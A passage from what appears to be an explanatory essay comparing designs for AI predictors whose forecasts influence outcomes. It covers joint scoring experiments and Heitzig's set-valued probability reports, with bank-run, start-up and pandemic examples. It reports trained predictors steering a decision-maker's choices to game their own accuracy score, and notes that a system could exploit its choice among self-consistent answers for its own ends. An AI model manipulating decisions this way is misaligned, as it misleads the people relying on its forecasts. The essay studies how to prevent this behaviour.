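*Joint Scoring Rules* tests the idea in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determines the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences reads the predictions and usually picks the action that looks best. Training deliberately includes the gradient through this choice, which gives an ordinary predictor an incentive to influence the choice.

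An ordinary predictor became more accurate about the actions it steered the decision-maker towards. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The less accurate its prediction for an action became, the more the predictor gained by keeping the decision-maker from taking that action. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising.

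A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. One treatment removed the gradient through the decision-maker's choice, as a stop-gradient would. Another made each predictor compete against an exact copy of itself. It worked about as well, as expected, since the two procedures produce nearly identical gradients. A third made each predictor compete against a slightly different version of itself, created by randomly switching off parts of the network. This removed the steering faster and more completely than the first treatment. That may be because, when the two versions disagree, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker takes the disputed action and tests their predictions.

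These results fit the theorem, but the simulated world has one decision-maker whose eight options are all on the list. In a bank run, thousands of depositors react to the forecast directly. A pair of predictions, one with a government guarantee of deposits and one without, would still frighten or reassure them, so conditioning on the government's action would remove only part of the influence.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

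Heitzig leaves the influence of a forecast in place, since people consult a predictor in order to be influenced by what they learn. Heitzig instead sees danger in the choice among self-consistent answers, which a capable system could learn to use for its own ends, and proposes reporting a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance.

In the example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the predictor announces a single probability p, the chance of success becomes

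g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. As with 60 per cent in the bank run, 0.8 is unstable, so repeated revision leads away from it. If the predictor declines to answer, the chance is 0.4.

The rule also needs to know how people react to a set. Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance towards 0.4. If m is the midpoint of the set C and w is the distance between its lowest and highest values, then

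f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

The natural requirement that the chance after announcing a set should lie in that set still leaves somebody with a choice, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 can both satisfy it. The whole range from 0 to 1 also satisfies it, but announcing that range gives no information about the chance.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader might narrow the set down and act on part of it, so the set must contain the chance that results from every part she could adopt, including the empty one, which stands for no answer. It must also contain nothing else:

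C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Here C′ ranges over all subsets of C. Enlarging C can only add to the collection on the right, because C keeps its existing subsets and gains new ones. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operation has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it does not require f to be continuous.

One can approach the smallest set by starting with nothing and adding reactions:

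1. With no answer, the chance of success is 0.40, so the set contains 0.40.
2. Announcing 0.40 alone would produce a chance of 0.31, so the set gains 0.31.
3. Announcing 0.31 alone would produce 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together would produce 0.27, so the set gains both.

Heitzig continued this on a computer. The minimal answer contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The process starts at 0.40, below the unstable answer, and moves towards 0.1 without reaching the optimistic possibilities.

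A more even-handed rule starts from 0.40 together with all three self-consistent answers and produces the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Both rules leave the predictor nothing to choose, but by the formula for f(C), the founder's chance of success is about 22 per cent after she reads the minimal set and about 41 per cent after she reads the even-handed one. The person who selects the rule now has the discretion that the predictor had. Heitzig calls the selection a real modelling decision and leaves open which rule is better.

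### The price in informativeness

A scattered set is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. The smallest such interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated revision would reach from there. This holds if g is continuous and never decreases, and if a range of numbers never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single numbers inside it.

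For depositors who react to ranges in this way, the newspaper would print "10 to 30 per cent". A depositor who withdraws her money only when the risk is above one half can act on that range, whereas the even-handed one, 10 to 90 per cent, gives her almost no information. However, a small error in estimating the chance of a run without a forecast could change the narrower range from mostly reassuring to alarming. If that chance were 59 per cent, the newspaper would print 10 to 59, and if it were 61 per cent, it would print 61 to 90.

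If a forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to a single probability and nothing is lost. If the influence is weak, the loss is usually small. For an event with a self-consistent forecast of 60 per cent and a 58 per cent chance without a forecast, the interval is only two points wide. In the pandemic example, the minimal set contains exactly 0 and 100 per cent. This set exists even though no single number is self-consistent, and it is correct whatever policymakers do, but they learn from it only that an outbreak will either certainly happen or certainly not happen.

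It is hard to devise a proper scoring rule for a set. Heitzig would avoid this by training an internal network to predict the chance of the event after each hypothetical report, and scoring those single probabilities in the usual way. A separate program would then find the set. But only the report that people actually read can be checked against an outcome, so the network's predictions for all the others would be guesses. The number of possible subsets also grows very quickly. In the start-up example, the set has four members after three rounds, so there are sixteen subsets to consider in the next.

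The guarantee about narrowing the set also rests on the assumption that the readers act as one person. If half the depositors acted on 10 per cent and the other half on 30, their joint reaction might not match the reaction to any single part of the set. Someone applying the design to a crowd would have to include such mixtures in f.

### Comparing the four designs

The table gives each design's answer to the bank run and to the pandemic example.

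| Design | What it removes | Bank run | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictor | The influence, in the cases that count for the score | 30% | 100% |
| Scientist AI | The reward for influence | 10%, if the Scaffold prefers less harm | About 50% |
| Joint scoring | The reward for influencing the action taken | No suitable question, because depositors react directly | 0% with distancing, 100% without |
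| Set of probabilities | The predictor's choice among self-consistent answers | 10% to 30%, or 10% to 90% if even-handed | 0% or 100% |

In all four designs, people who read the answer still react to it. The designs differ in whether that reaction can affect the answer, and in who is responsible when it does.

Joint scoring gives the most useful answer in the pandemic example, because the policymakers learn what each option would lead to. I would choose it wherever one person or body decides and can list the options. For a crowd of depositors, the counterfactual answer is the easiest to explain, but it needs hidden trials that one town's bank can't supply. Scientist AI would give the newspaper an accurate number and a deliberate choice in the bank's favour, if somebody can build a Predictor that meets the requirements.

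The designs can also be combined. Heitzig suggests using the set-valued rule in the Scaffold of Scientist AI when it has to choose among self-consistent answers. The Guardrail could use sets as well. The Scaffold would publish the answer if the whole range of estimated harm lay below the limit, withhold it if the whole range lay above, and refer the question to a person if the range extended across the limit.
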